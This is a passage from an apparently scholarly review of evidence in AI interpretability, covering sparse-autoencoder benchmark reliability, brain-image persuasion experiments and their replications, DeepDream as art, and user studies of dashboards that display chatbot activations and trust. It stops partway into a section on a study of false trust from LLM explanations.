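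Claims about particular features can still have good support even if an average interpretability score is flawed. The evidence about the feature for errors in code, for instance, doesn't depend on such a score.

### Benchmarks that fall as training proceeds

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin first scored the same autoencoder five times on each test, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two single scores must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. The minimum reliable difference was 0.016 for automated interpretability, where s was 0.004, and 0.035 for SAEBench's standard probing test with one feature.

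In the previous study, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is larger than the minimum for that measure, but the probing gap, also 0.03, is slightly smaller than the minimum for probing. The comparison is rough, because the two studies scored interpretability on different samples of features and Chanin's figures leave out differences between training runs. But it suggests that the trained autoencoder was slightly more interpretable by this measure, and that a single probing score from each autoencoder would not have been enough to tell them apart.

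A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin found that an autoencoder's scores on two of the tests can get worse as it trains, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. One test removes the features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. The other checks whether removing the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate autoencoders.

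The most reliable of the benchmarks was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it did not distinguish similar autoencoders well. When Chanin compared four variants of the same design, they differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. With most of these tests, researchers who announce a winner after a single run may therefore be reporting the effect of a random seed.

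Chanin also used artificial data to check whether scores rise with an autoencoder's true quality. Automated interpretability, the score most closely tied to dashboards, couldn't be checked this way because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

### What researchers should report

*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Its reporting steps are:

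1. State which behavior and inputs the explanation covers, which kinds of explanation the study considered, and how it measured their errors.
2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Check whether other explanations fit equally well. If they do, report the whole set.
4. Show how the result varies with random seeds, datasets and choices in the analysis.
5. Compare the result with controls, and explain what each control rules out.
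6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

Many controls take little computation. Researchers can shuffle labels or randomly rotate a layer's activations without retraining the language model, and 19 random versions are enough for a p-value of 0.05. Controls that require new autoencoders take longer. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each autoencoder, so 19 would take nine and a half days. They suggest the more modest standard of training their three baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds where possible, and examining the gap between the design and the baselines on each measure separately.

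These requirements are for testing claims, and *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, so someone who browses dashboards for ideas doesn't need a control for each one. But when a paper presents a dashboard as evidence that a model has learned something, it would help to print a dashboard from a randomized control next to it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for the salmon.

The researchers would have to choose both dashboards the same way. If they searched 73,728 features for the one that best fits "deception", the fair comparison is the best fit among 73,728 control features, because a randomly chosen control feature would almost certainly look worse.

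## Do pictures that carry no evidence make a claim more believable?

Some pictures of neural networks aren't meant as evidence, such as art, cover illustrations and the glowing brains in news stories. Psychologists have tested a similar case and found that printing a brain scan beside a news article does little to make readers agree with the article. Irrelevant wording about the brain had a larger effect. These results are reassuring about decorative pictures, but less so about interpretability figures, which are often the evidence itself.

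### DeepDream as research and as art

DeepDream began as research. Its creator, Alexander Mordvintsev, told the art website Artnome (2018) that he was originally trying to make a network add fine detail to real photographs. The network added details, but not the ones he expected. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced the technique as a way to study why some models work and others don't. Two weeks later, the three released the code in *DeepDream* (2015) and wrote that the process had given them some insight into how networks classify images and had also produced "beautiful art". The following February, Tyka's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (2016) announced an exhibition and auction of 29 works that artists had made with neural networks.

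DeepDream uses much the same optimization as feature visualization, but it usually starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever patterns a chosen layer detects in it. In *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), the artist Gene Kogan describes getting hybrids such as "puppy slugs" and "camel-birds", and rarer forms, such as bowls shaped like chalices, when he switched to other layers. Such a picture shows that part of the network responds to something like a dog's face or a chalice, but it doesn't show how the network would classify the original photograph, because the procedure exaggerates patterns that may have been very faint in it. The name "DeepDream" also suggests that the network has a mind that dreams, but the procedure provides no evidence of this.

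The most expensive work at the auction was an $8,000 print, almost two meters wide, by the artist Memo Akten. Akten started from a satellite image and describes the print as a portrait of GCHQ, the British surveillance agency. The accompanying text, memo.tv's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), compares mass surveillance to a god that people are building for themselves. The print is a comment on who pays for machine learning and what they want it for. Akten could have made the same point with a different network, so the print is not a finding about the network used to make it.

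A cover illustration for an interpretability article usually contains very little information about a model. A drawing of overlapping colored threads might help a reader grasp superposition, but it might also lead them to believe that researchers have looked inside a model and seen something like threads.

### Glowing brains and borrowed anatomy

In *Blueprints Of Intelligence*, the artist and researcher Philipp Schmitt describes the pictures that usually accompany news about AI. Many show humanoid robots from science fiction. Others combine circuit boards or binary code with a brain, often in blue. A reader can't learn anything about a particular system from these pictures, which Schmitt calls purely decorative. But they suggest that AI is like a person, or that a brain could be intelligent without a body.

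Schmitt thinks the architecture diagram, which shows the parts of a network and how information flows between them, is a better picture of AI. The earliest diagrams borrowed from anatomy. When Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced the artificial neuron in 1943, they drew neurons by hand as connected triangles, which remind Schmitt of Santiago Ramón y Cajal's drawings of brain cells. Illustrations of Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a room-sized machine from 1958 that classified images, showed a "retina" and cell-like structures, although the retina was square, unlike any animal's. Later illustrations of Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, a 1959 system that learned to translate Morse code, show demons. Each demon listens for one letter and shouts when it recognizes it, and another demon decides which to believe.

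Modern diagrams look more like engineering flowcharts, which Schmitt takes as a sign that the field has distanced itself from the human example. A flowchart is less likely to make a reader think of a brain, but it can still suggest too much. An architecture diagram is good evidence of how a network is connected but no evidence of what it has learned, because a trained network and a copy with random weights have the same diagram.

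Schmitt argues that popular images of AI are harmful because metaphors influence how people develop technologies and make policy about them. This is plausible, but the essay supports it with examples and comparisons to nuclear power and stem cell research, and does not measure what readers believe. Research on pictures of real brains is the best place to find such measurements.

### The experiments that made brain images famous

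Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Researchers often present the results as a picture of a brain with colored patches. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) asked whether such pictures make research seem more credible.

In the first experiment, 156 students read three short articles about invented studies. One article concluded that watching television improves math skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. This reasoning is bad because two activities can use the same part of the brain without one improving the other. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated each article from 1 to 4 on whether its scientific reasoning made sense. Ratings were highest for articles with a brain image.

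The bar graph showed the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image also showed that the active patches had similar shapes and locations. That detail slightly strengthens an argument based on similar brain activity, so some of the higher rating may have been reasonable.

A second experiment compared the brain image with a colorful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. Ratings were again higher with the brain image, but the difference was significant only under a test that assumes in advance that the brain image could not lower ratings (t = 1.85 with 128 students).

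In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", some with a brain image and some without. Those who saw the image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector, by 0.26 points on the four-point scale. This was the largest of the three effects, at 0.40 standard deviations.

McCabe and Castel described their effects as small to medium, but critics of brain imaging were less careful. They took up the idea that the pictures overwhelm people's judgment, and some worried about how the pictures would affect juries.

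### Ten replications

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on the third experiment but had trouble reproducing its result. They then ran it ten times with a total of 1,971 people, including students, members of the public and online workers. The original effect had been larger when the article included an expert's criticism of the lie-detector claim, so they used that version in half of their experiments.

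In four of the ten experiments, people who saw the brain image agreed slightly less than those who did not. When Michael and colleagues combined all ten with the original data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The average would change by the same amount if seven of every 100 readers moved up one point, for example from "disagree" to "agree", and the rest gave the same answer. The original estimate is equivalent to 26 of every 100 readers moving up one point.

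The original result can be too high even if nobody made a mistake. With about 54 people in each group and the spread in their ratings, McCabe and Castel needed a difference of about 0.25 points for statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.07 points, any significant result from an experiment of that size would overestimate it more than threefold. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.6, researchers would need about 1,150 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

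The main limitation is that all ten replications used the same article, so they are strong evidence about that article but weaker evidence about brain images in general. *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) used six other texts, three invented and three from news sites, in three experiments with 988 people. Everyone saw the texts with a brain scan, a photograph or, in two of the experiments, a bar chart.

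In the smallest of Hook and Farah's three experiments, with 180 people, readers rated texts with brain scans as more interesting, at 78 out of 100, compared with about 70 for texts with photographs or charts. The two larger experiments didn't find this difference, and brain scans didn't make the research significantly more credible in any of the three. In the largest, average agreement with the articles' conclusions on a five-point scale was 3.72 with brain scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with charts. Hook and Farah had no group without pictures, so their experiments can't rule out that pictures of any kind help. The ten replications did have such a group, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone.

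One of the main worries, as with early X-rays, was how brain images would affect courts. This time, researchers measured the effect with mock juries. According to Hook and Farah, the studies available in 2013 suggest that an expert's testimony about the brain can influence jurors, but that adding a brain image makes little or no difference. In one exception, Saks and colleagues reported in 2014 that brain images alone made mock jurors less likely to choose a death sentence.

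### When brain images did have an effect

Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, also found no effect in four experiments. In a fifth, people compared a brain image with other ways of showing the same kind of data. Those who saw the brain image after another version rated it about half a standard deviation higher, but those who saw it first rated it no higher than the version that followed.

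McCabe and Castel may have found an effect in their first two experiments because each student saw several kinds of picture. Seeing more than one makes the difference between them obvious, and that difference may seem relevant to the rating. This doesn't explain the effect in their third experiment, in which each student saw only one version.

Another explanation, which Schweitzer gave to the science news site Medical Xpress (2014), is that brain images had become less persuasive as people got used to them. The evidence for this is weak. In a later meta-analysis of 60 experiments on brain images and wording about the brain, effects fell by only about 0.01 standard deviations per year, and the decline was not statistically significant. If people had become more skeptical of neuroscience in general, its vocabulary should also have stopped impressing them, but it still does.

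### Irrelevant wording has a larger effect

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues published a related experiment without pictures in 2008. They paired descriptions of psychological findings with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and a circuit in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic. Novices and students in a neuroscience class found the bad explanations more satisfying with this addition, but neuroscientists did not.

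Michael and colleagues repeated this experiment five times with bad explanations. Across these repeats and the original data, the irrelevant wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). They suggest that a brain image may have had little effect in their other experiments because the article was full of neuroscience that might already have persuaded readers.

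In the first experiment of *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015), 91 students rated explanations with nothing added, with an irrelevant sentence about the brain, or with that sentence and a matching brain image. The sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, and adding the image raised them by only another 0.05.

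The table gives each effect as a share of the rating scale's full range. The studies asked different questions, so the comparison between wording and image within one experiment is the most reliable.

| Study | What the researchers added | Rise in rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and Castel, third experiment | Brain image | 0.26 | 8.7% |
| Michael and colleagues, pooled | Brain image | 0.07 | 2.4% |
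| Michael and colleagues, pooled | Irrelevant wording | 0.40 | 6.7% |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues | Irrelevant wording | 0.88 | 14.7% |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues | Brain image on top of the wording | 0.05 | 0.8% |

Part of the effect of wording could come from length, since an extra sentence may make an explanation look more thorough. To test this, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared irrelevant neuroscience with equally irrelevant sentences from other fields. Neuroscience raised ratings by 0.31 points more than social science in one experiment, and by 0.33 points more than fields such as genetics, physics and computer science in another. Length and the prestige of science therefore can't fully explain the effect. The researchers suggest that people already believe the brain is the best explanation of the mind, so any mention of it sounds like progress.

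Neuroscience doesn't seem to need technical vocabulary to make an explanation more appealing. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), jargon such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than a plain phrase such as "brain scans".

More recent evidence supports the effect of wording but shows how much it varies. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study in which 430 people with different levels of expertise rated explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The paper also reports ratings collected in class over many years from 887 biology and biochemistry students, who read explanations of the curse of knowledge. They found a good explanation less satisfying with irrelevant neuroscience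 (0.28) than without it (0.83), on a scale from −2 to 2. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations, so a result from a single topic may not hold for others.

### Feeling convinced and feeling informed

The meta-analysis of 60 experiments that Väth and colleagues also discuss covers both pictures and wording. It found a small average effect on people without expertise, about 0.25 standard deviations, with stronger effects for text than for images. After the researchers removed outliers, the effect was 0.28 on how satisfying or understandable people found the material, but only 0.09 on whether they agreed with it. Most of the experiments on agreement came from either McCabe and Castel or Michael and colleagues. The researchers noticed the difference between the two outcomes only after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test.

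Other experiments support this. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah found in 2014 that irrelevant neuroscience raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations but did not make them better at spotting a flaw in the study they were reading about. Ikeda and colleagues found in 2013 that readers felt they understood a text better with brain pictures than with bar graphs, but their actual understanding did not improve.

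A picture could therefore make readers too confident that they understand a claim, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind about it. Readers who feel well informed have less reason to read the methods section.

### Trivial charts

Brain images might be a special case, but Aner Tal and Brian Wansink studied a more ordinary kind of picture in a 2014 paper. They reported that adding a chart to a text about a drug made people believe more strongly that the drug worked, even though the chart seemed to add nothing important. They explained the effect by saying that people associate charts with science.

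Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried to replicate this result four times, with 623 people on two crowdsourcing platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. They also tested another explanation for the original result, that the chart helps people judge how effective the drug is. The chart did seem to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly. FORRT's *Blinded with science* entry, part of a public record of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

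A chart may help people understand a claim, and this matters even if the effect is small. Suppose a text says that a drug cuts the number of people who catch a cold from 87 to 47 in every 100. A reader who skims may miss the size of the difference in the text but see it at once in two bars of different heights. If that reader then has more faith in the drug, the chart has informed them rather than fooled them. An experiment that measures only belief can't tell whether a chart informed people or fooled them. It also has to measure whether people understood the numbers, or include a drug that barely works and check whether the chart lowers belief in it.

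### What carries over to interpretability

None of these experiments used pictures of neural networks, such as interpretability art or feature dashboards, so any conclusion about interpretability is an extrapolation. The extrapolation seems fairly safe for purely decorative pictures. A drawing of threads at the top of an article about superposition probably won't persuade many readers who would otherwise have disagreed with the article.

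Schmitt's worry about pictures of glowing brains is harder to settle, because it concerns how people imagine AI after seeing hundreds of these pictures over many years. The experiments showed people a few pictures once and asked about a specific claim. Their results could all be correct without ruling out a slow change in what people think AI is.

The null results are much less reassuring about pictures that researchers offer as evidence. In the replications, the article already contained the argument, and the brain image added almost nothing. On a feature dashboard, the shaded passages are the reason to believe the label, so a careful reader should find the label more believable after seeing them. But the passages may look just as good when the claim is wrong, as with a "bridge" feature from a random network. Taking that dashboard as proof that the network has learned about bridges is a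 natural mistake, and readers can't detect it by studying the picture more closely, because the picture is accurate.

Michael and colleagues' explanation for their result gives another reason for caution. They suggest that pictures can make a text easier to process when they connect it to something the reader already knows, and that people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. A brain scan doesn't help in this way if the reader doesn't know where the frontal lobes are, and a two-dimensional map of features may not help most people either. But anyone can easily connect a synthetic image with a recognizable dog's face, or a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge with the name in orange, to something familiar. If the explanation is right, these pictures could be more persuasive than brain scans.

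The effect that Schweitzer and colleagues found is relevant to people who compare several pieces of work, such as reviewers, funders and journalists, because they are in roughly the same position as the participants who saw a brain image after a plainer version. A commentary on the study published by the radio station KNKX (2013) suggests that brain images may matter most when they stand out and people lack a better way to judge the quality of research. This fairly describes someone outside interpretability who has to choose between two papers.

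The results on wording may be the most relevant. Suppose someone explains that a chatbot refused to answer a medical question because it declines questions of that kind. This explanation is circular. Adding "A refusal feature in the middle layers is active" still doesn't explain why the chatbot refused this question but not a similar one. If people treat a model's internals as they seem to treat the brain, many will find the longer explanation more satisfying anyway. Labels such as "deception", which a dashboard always prints beside the picture, could have a similar influence, so removing the picture might not solve the problem.

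The analogy is limited because the neuroscience in the experiments was irrelevant by design, while the extra sentence about the refusal feature could be useful if researchers had shown that setting the feature to zero makes the model answer. The effect also seems to depend on people's intuitions about brains, and their intuitions about features may be weaker.

Researchers could test this directly. They could give readers a claim about a feature in one of four forms: text alone, text with a decorative drawing, text with the feature's real dashboard, or text with a dashboard from a randomized control. Half the claims would be true and half false. Readers would say whether they believed the claim and how well they thought they understood it. They would then predict where the feature is active in new passages. If the drawing made readers feel they understood more without improving their predictions,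 it would be misleading even if it left their beliefs unchanged. If the control dashboard persuaded readers as much as the real one, it would mean they can't tell good evidence from bad. Researchers would need to test several claims, since results can vary so much from one topic to another.

### The case for art

A picture that isn't evidence can still be useful. Schmitt suggests reading architecture diagrams like poems, for what they reveal about how their makers think about intelligence. For example, a viewer who notices that no animal has a square retina like the Perceptron's may ask where else the comparison with vision fails. Akten's print leads viewers to ask questions about money and power that a dashboard would not prompt.

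Art can also lead to research. Mordvintsev found DeepDream by making a classifier do something nobody had built it for and paying attention when the result was strange. Kogan's bowls are at least a hint about what one layer of the network detects. A researcher could test this hypothesis by checking whether photographs of bowls activate that layer more strongly than photographs of other round objects, and the evidence would then come from the photographs rather than from Kogan's picture.

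The same image can be art on a gallery wall and a scientific figure in a paper, and it can easily lose its caption when people share it. To learn anything about the model from it, a viewer needs information that isn't in the image, such as the network, the layer, the starting photograph and how many other results the maker threw away. Artists have no obligation to provide this, but researchers who open an article with a striking image could either provide it or say that the image is an illustration.

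## Do interfaces that show a model's internals improve judgment or only raise trust?

People who try an interface that shows a model's internals usually like it and want to use it again. There is much less evidence that it helps them judge the model. Several studies measured mostly opinions, and the most favorable one scored people against the numbers displayed in its own chart.

Studies of these interfaces often run together four different outcomes:

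- **Perceived helpfulness** is how useful people say the display was.
- **Stated trust** is how much they say they trust the model or the display.
- **Predictive accuracy** is how well they predict what the model will do.
- **Appropriate reliance** is following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. It is calibrated trust put into practice.

Researchers can measure helpfulness and stated trust with a questionnaire. To measure accuracy and reliance, they need a task with right answers that don't come from the display.

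### Data scientists, apartments and a copying machine

Researchers worried that displays could mislead even professionals before feature dashboards existed. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two common tools that plot how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as missing ages filled in with the average age. They then surveyed 197 data scientists, some of whom saw plots the researchers had altered. Many participants took the plots at face value, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

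In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its full formula or only its output. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. People who saw either formula were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake. For example, the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment's unusual layout.

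Although the formula was completely faithful, showing it helped people predict the model but harmed another kind of judgment. Researchers who measured only how well people predicted the model would have recommended showing it.

An explanation can also influence people even when it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a copying machine to let someone go ahead of them. For a small favor, 60 percent agreed when they heard no reason, 94 percent when they heard a real one, and 93 percent when the reason was only that the person had to make copies. For a larger favor, the empty reason had no effect. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on an app in 2019 and found that empty explanations of its recommendations could produce about as much stated trust as real ones. A rise in trust after people see a display is therefore weak evidence that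 its content persuaded them.

### Eighty people design a chatbot

The clearest test of stated trust is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), which asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a chatbot's personality. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity, computed from the model's activations. The other 38 saw only a list of traits and definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and revise the prompt.

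The chart's numbers come from directions in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. For each trait, the researchers averaged the activations from responses that showed the trait and subtracted the average from responses that showed its opposite. If b is the resulting direction and a is the list of activations at the end of the system prompt, the score is

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Suppose b is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a is (2, 1). The score is (6 + 4)/5, or 2. The researchers then divided each score by the largest score from prompts written to bring out the trait. If that maximum was 4, the chart would show 0.5.

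The scores were better for some traits than for others. To check them, the researchers had another language model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humor and toxicity, but only about 56 percent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 34 percent for hallucination (making things up). All the traits look equally definite on the chart, so a user would not know that the hallucination score deserves the least confidence. The check also compared the scores with the levels the prompts were meant to express, not with the chatbot's replies.

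People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. After the chat, their trust in the chatbot averaged 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the group without the chart (p = 0.042).

Little else differed between the groups. They were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behavior, wrote about the same number of prompts (1.64 with the chart and 1.58 without), sent similar numbers of messages, and ended up with chatbots that scored about the same on every trait.

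Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust in the chatbot, and they suggest this happened because people could see how a prompt affects activations. They consider it a good sign that people did not also become more confident in their own predictions. They think transparency can support informed consent even if it doesn't give people control.

The evidence for the increase is weaker than this suggests. The researchers also asked about trust before anyone saw the chart, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The group that was about to see the chart already had somewhat higher trust, though not significantly so (p = 0.193). The chart can't have caused this initial gap, which was about 0.3 points if ratings varied about as much before the chat as after it. That is well over half of the final difference of 0.47.

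The researchers compared the groups on four ratings after the chat, and only trust differed significantly (p = 0.042). That difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125.

The null results warrant similar caution. With about 40 people in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. People also rarely revised their prompts, which left little opportunity for improvement from the chart. Karny and colleagues add that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot.

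Even a real increase in trust would not be good or bad in itself. If the chart shows that a chatbot flatters its users, a person who reads it correctly should trust that chatbot less. Each group's average trust can't show whether people learned something or were merely reassured. The researchers recorded scores for every chatbot in both groups, so they could check whether trust fell as the sycophancy score rose, and whether it fell more steeply among people who saw the chart.

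### Did people misjudge their chatbots?

*Neural Transparency* also reports that people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits it could analyze, and gives this as the reason such charts are needed. People expected their chatbots to score higher than they did on honesty, encouragement and humor, and lower on sycophancy and seriousness.

Part of this gap may come from the units. The researchers converted a participant's empathy rating of 9 out of 10 to 0.8, because 5 was the neutral midpoint. A score of 0.5 on the chart means half of the largest score the researchers obtained for that trait. Nobody told participants about that maximum, and a different set of prompts would have changed it. The two numbers can therefore differ even if a participant predicts the chatbot's behavior well. The order of participants' ratings doesn't depend on units in this way, and it matched the order of the scores quite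 well. Their predictions rose with the scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

People also made these predictions before the chart appeared and weren't asked to repeat them afterward. The study therefore tests whether people feel more able to predict unintended behavior, not whether the chart improves their predictions of the chatbot's traits.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) published a later version of *Neural Transparency* in the proceedings of a user interface conference. Its abstract describes the same 80 people and the same conclusions, including that the chart "significantly increased user trust." MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026) introduced the work to the public as a tool that lets everyday users "glimpse inside an AI's neural network." The chart shows only eight directions that the researchers chose and scaled, so this description suggests a more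 direct view than the chart gives.

### When the chart is also the answer key

The same team measured accuracy in a larger study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). They recruited 246 people to talk with chatbots based on Llama-3.1-8B. Everyone first had a ten-minute conversation without a chart. For a second conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no chart, a chart computed once from the system prompt, or a chart that updated after every message and showed each trait's history.

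After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on six traits. The researchers compared these ratings with the average scores computed from the model's activations:

error = √[Σ (rating − score)² / 6]

Ratings and scores both run from −1 to 1. A person has an error of 0.6 if they are off by 0.6 on all six traits, or if they are exactly right on five and off by 1.47 on the sixth.

People who saw either chart had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people who saw none. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the updating chart than with the fixed one. The benefit was concentrated in conversations with a chatbot that could play any role the user proposed and whose scores fluctuated more.

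Karny and colleagues use "better calibration" to mean that people's ratings agreed more closely with the scores, which the chart displays. A person could therefore do better by remembering the chart, whether or not the scores describe the chatbot accurately. The largest improvement, 0.49 standard deviations, came when people rated the chatbot before talking to it, with the chart next to the rating form. The researchers treat that result mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

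They reply that people had to judge the whole conversation, which takes more than reading one value. This is fair for the fixed chart, which soon went out of date. It is less convincing for the updating chart, because someone who saw the empathy score stay low for nine turns could give a low rating without paying attention to what the chatbot said.

One participant asked the chatbot for advice about making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator. The participant looked at the updating chart but preferred to judge from the replies, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the rating counts as a very large error in the study. But Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. As a judgment of how the chatbot treats people, the rating may have been right and the score wrong.

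The other participant saw the fixed chart, which described the chatbot as very mildly empathetic, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring." This participant read the text carefully and gave a rating of −0.7, close to the score, which had dropped to −0.65 after the conversation turned to personal finance. The fixed chart did not show that drop.

Two cases are too few to show how often the scores are right, but the researchers also validated them in other ways. The intended level of a trait in a system prompt explained at least 90 percent of the variation in its score, and messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score in the expected direction. Some of these changes were tiny, though. For example, messages designed to make the standard assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. A more relevant check would be to have independent readers rate the actual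 conversations without seeing any scores.

Such a check could also explain an odd result from the first conversation, when nobody had a chart. People's ratings were further from the scores after they talked with the chatbot than before. Karny and colleagues infer that a model's output doesn't help people understand its underlying behavior. Another possibility is that the scores miss something people can see in the replies.

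Stated trust followed a different pattern than in the 2025 study. Among people who never saw a chart, trust rose by 0.27 points out of 7, and confidence in predicting the chatbot rose by 0.41. Neither rose significantly in the groups with charts. The researchers take this as a sign that charts temper overconfidence. That is plausible, but a significant rise in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Showing that requires comparing the changes directly. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect that a chart of this kind reliably raises trust.

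Karny and colleagues also point out that a company could deliberately make the chart show less sycophancy than its model has. Users who had learned to rely on the chart rather than their own reading of the replies would be the easiest to fool.

### A dashboard that people can argue with

*Neural Transparency* builds on a dashboard that shows how a chatbot represents its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. The dashboard displays the probes' predictions during the conversation. Users can also set an attribute themselves, for example changing gender to male, which changes the activations and produces a new answer.

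Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used an ordinary chatbot, then one with the display, then one with the display and the controls. They asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78 percent of the time.

In interviews, ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it was right about them. Trust often fell when the controls exposed stereotypes. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. Another participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low.

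People's trust rose or fell depending on what they found, which is closer to calibrated trust than a general rise would be. But some of them may have judged the dashboard by whether it described them correctly, when it is meant to show the model's assumptions, even mistaken ones. The dashboard showed one man that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, and the chatbot was in fact suggesting dresses. Since the dashboard was apparently right about the model, he had good reason to trust the chatbot less and the dashboard more, but a single question about trust would mix the two.

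The controls probably helped more than the display did, because they let people run small experiments. Someone who changes one assumption and sees a shorter trip has direct evidence that the assumption affects the answer. Chen and colleagues had tested the controls on 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4, another language model, correctly matched two answers to their settings 93 to 100 percent of the time. Users can't check a chart this way if it has no controls.

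The study can't show how much the display and the controls each contributed, because participants filled in a questionnaire after using the ordinary chatbot and after using the display with controls, but not after using the display alone. With 19 people, the counts are only a rough guide to how common each reaction is. Chen and colleagues present the dashboard as a prototype for finding design problems. The interviews are informative for that purpose; the team had not expected the shortened trip, for example.

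### Ratings without a test

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) evaluated an animated tool for teaching people how small neural networks learn. Green pulses carry activations forward, red pulses carry errors back, and each weight changes when the red pulse arrives. Thirty-one graduate students tried this tool and six others for five to seven minutes each and then filled in questionnaires.

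NeuroViz had the highest average trust rating, 4.20 out of 5. After correction for multiple tests, its rating was significantly higher than that of only one other tool, Netron (3.63), which displays a network's structure without animation. The order changed when participants ranked five of the tools by how trustworthy their explanations were, with TensorFlow Playground first, CNN Explainer second and NeuroViz third.

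The abstract reports that over 70 percent of participants felt the visualizations had substantially increased their sense of transparency. That figure is based on the 26 people who gave a clear answer, 19 of whom said so. Those 19 are 61 percent of all 31 participants. The question was also about the tools in general, so the result can't be attributed to NeuroViz alone.

Nobody tested whether the students had learned anything. A test would have been easy, because questions about a small network's behavior have exact answers. Researchers could have paused the animation before a weight changed and asked students whether it would go up or down, then asked the same question about a network they hadn't seen. The results are decent evidence that students find NeuroViz pleasant and clear, but they don't show whether it teaches better than TensorFlow Playground, which scored about the same for usability.

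### The most helpful explanation was not the most useful

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a study of written explanations, comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance. The researchers gave 125 high school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The problems were meant to be too hard for most participants to solve themselves, so that the explanation would matter.

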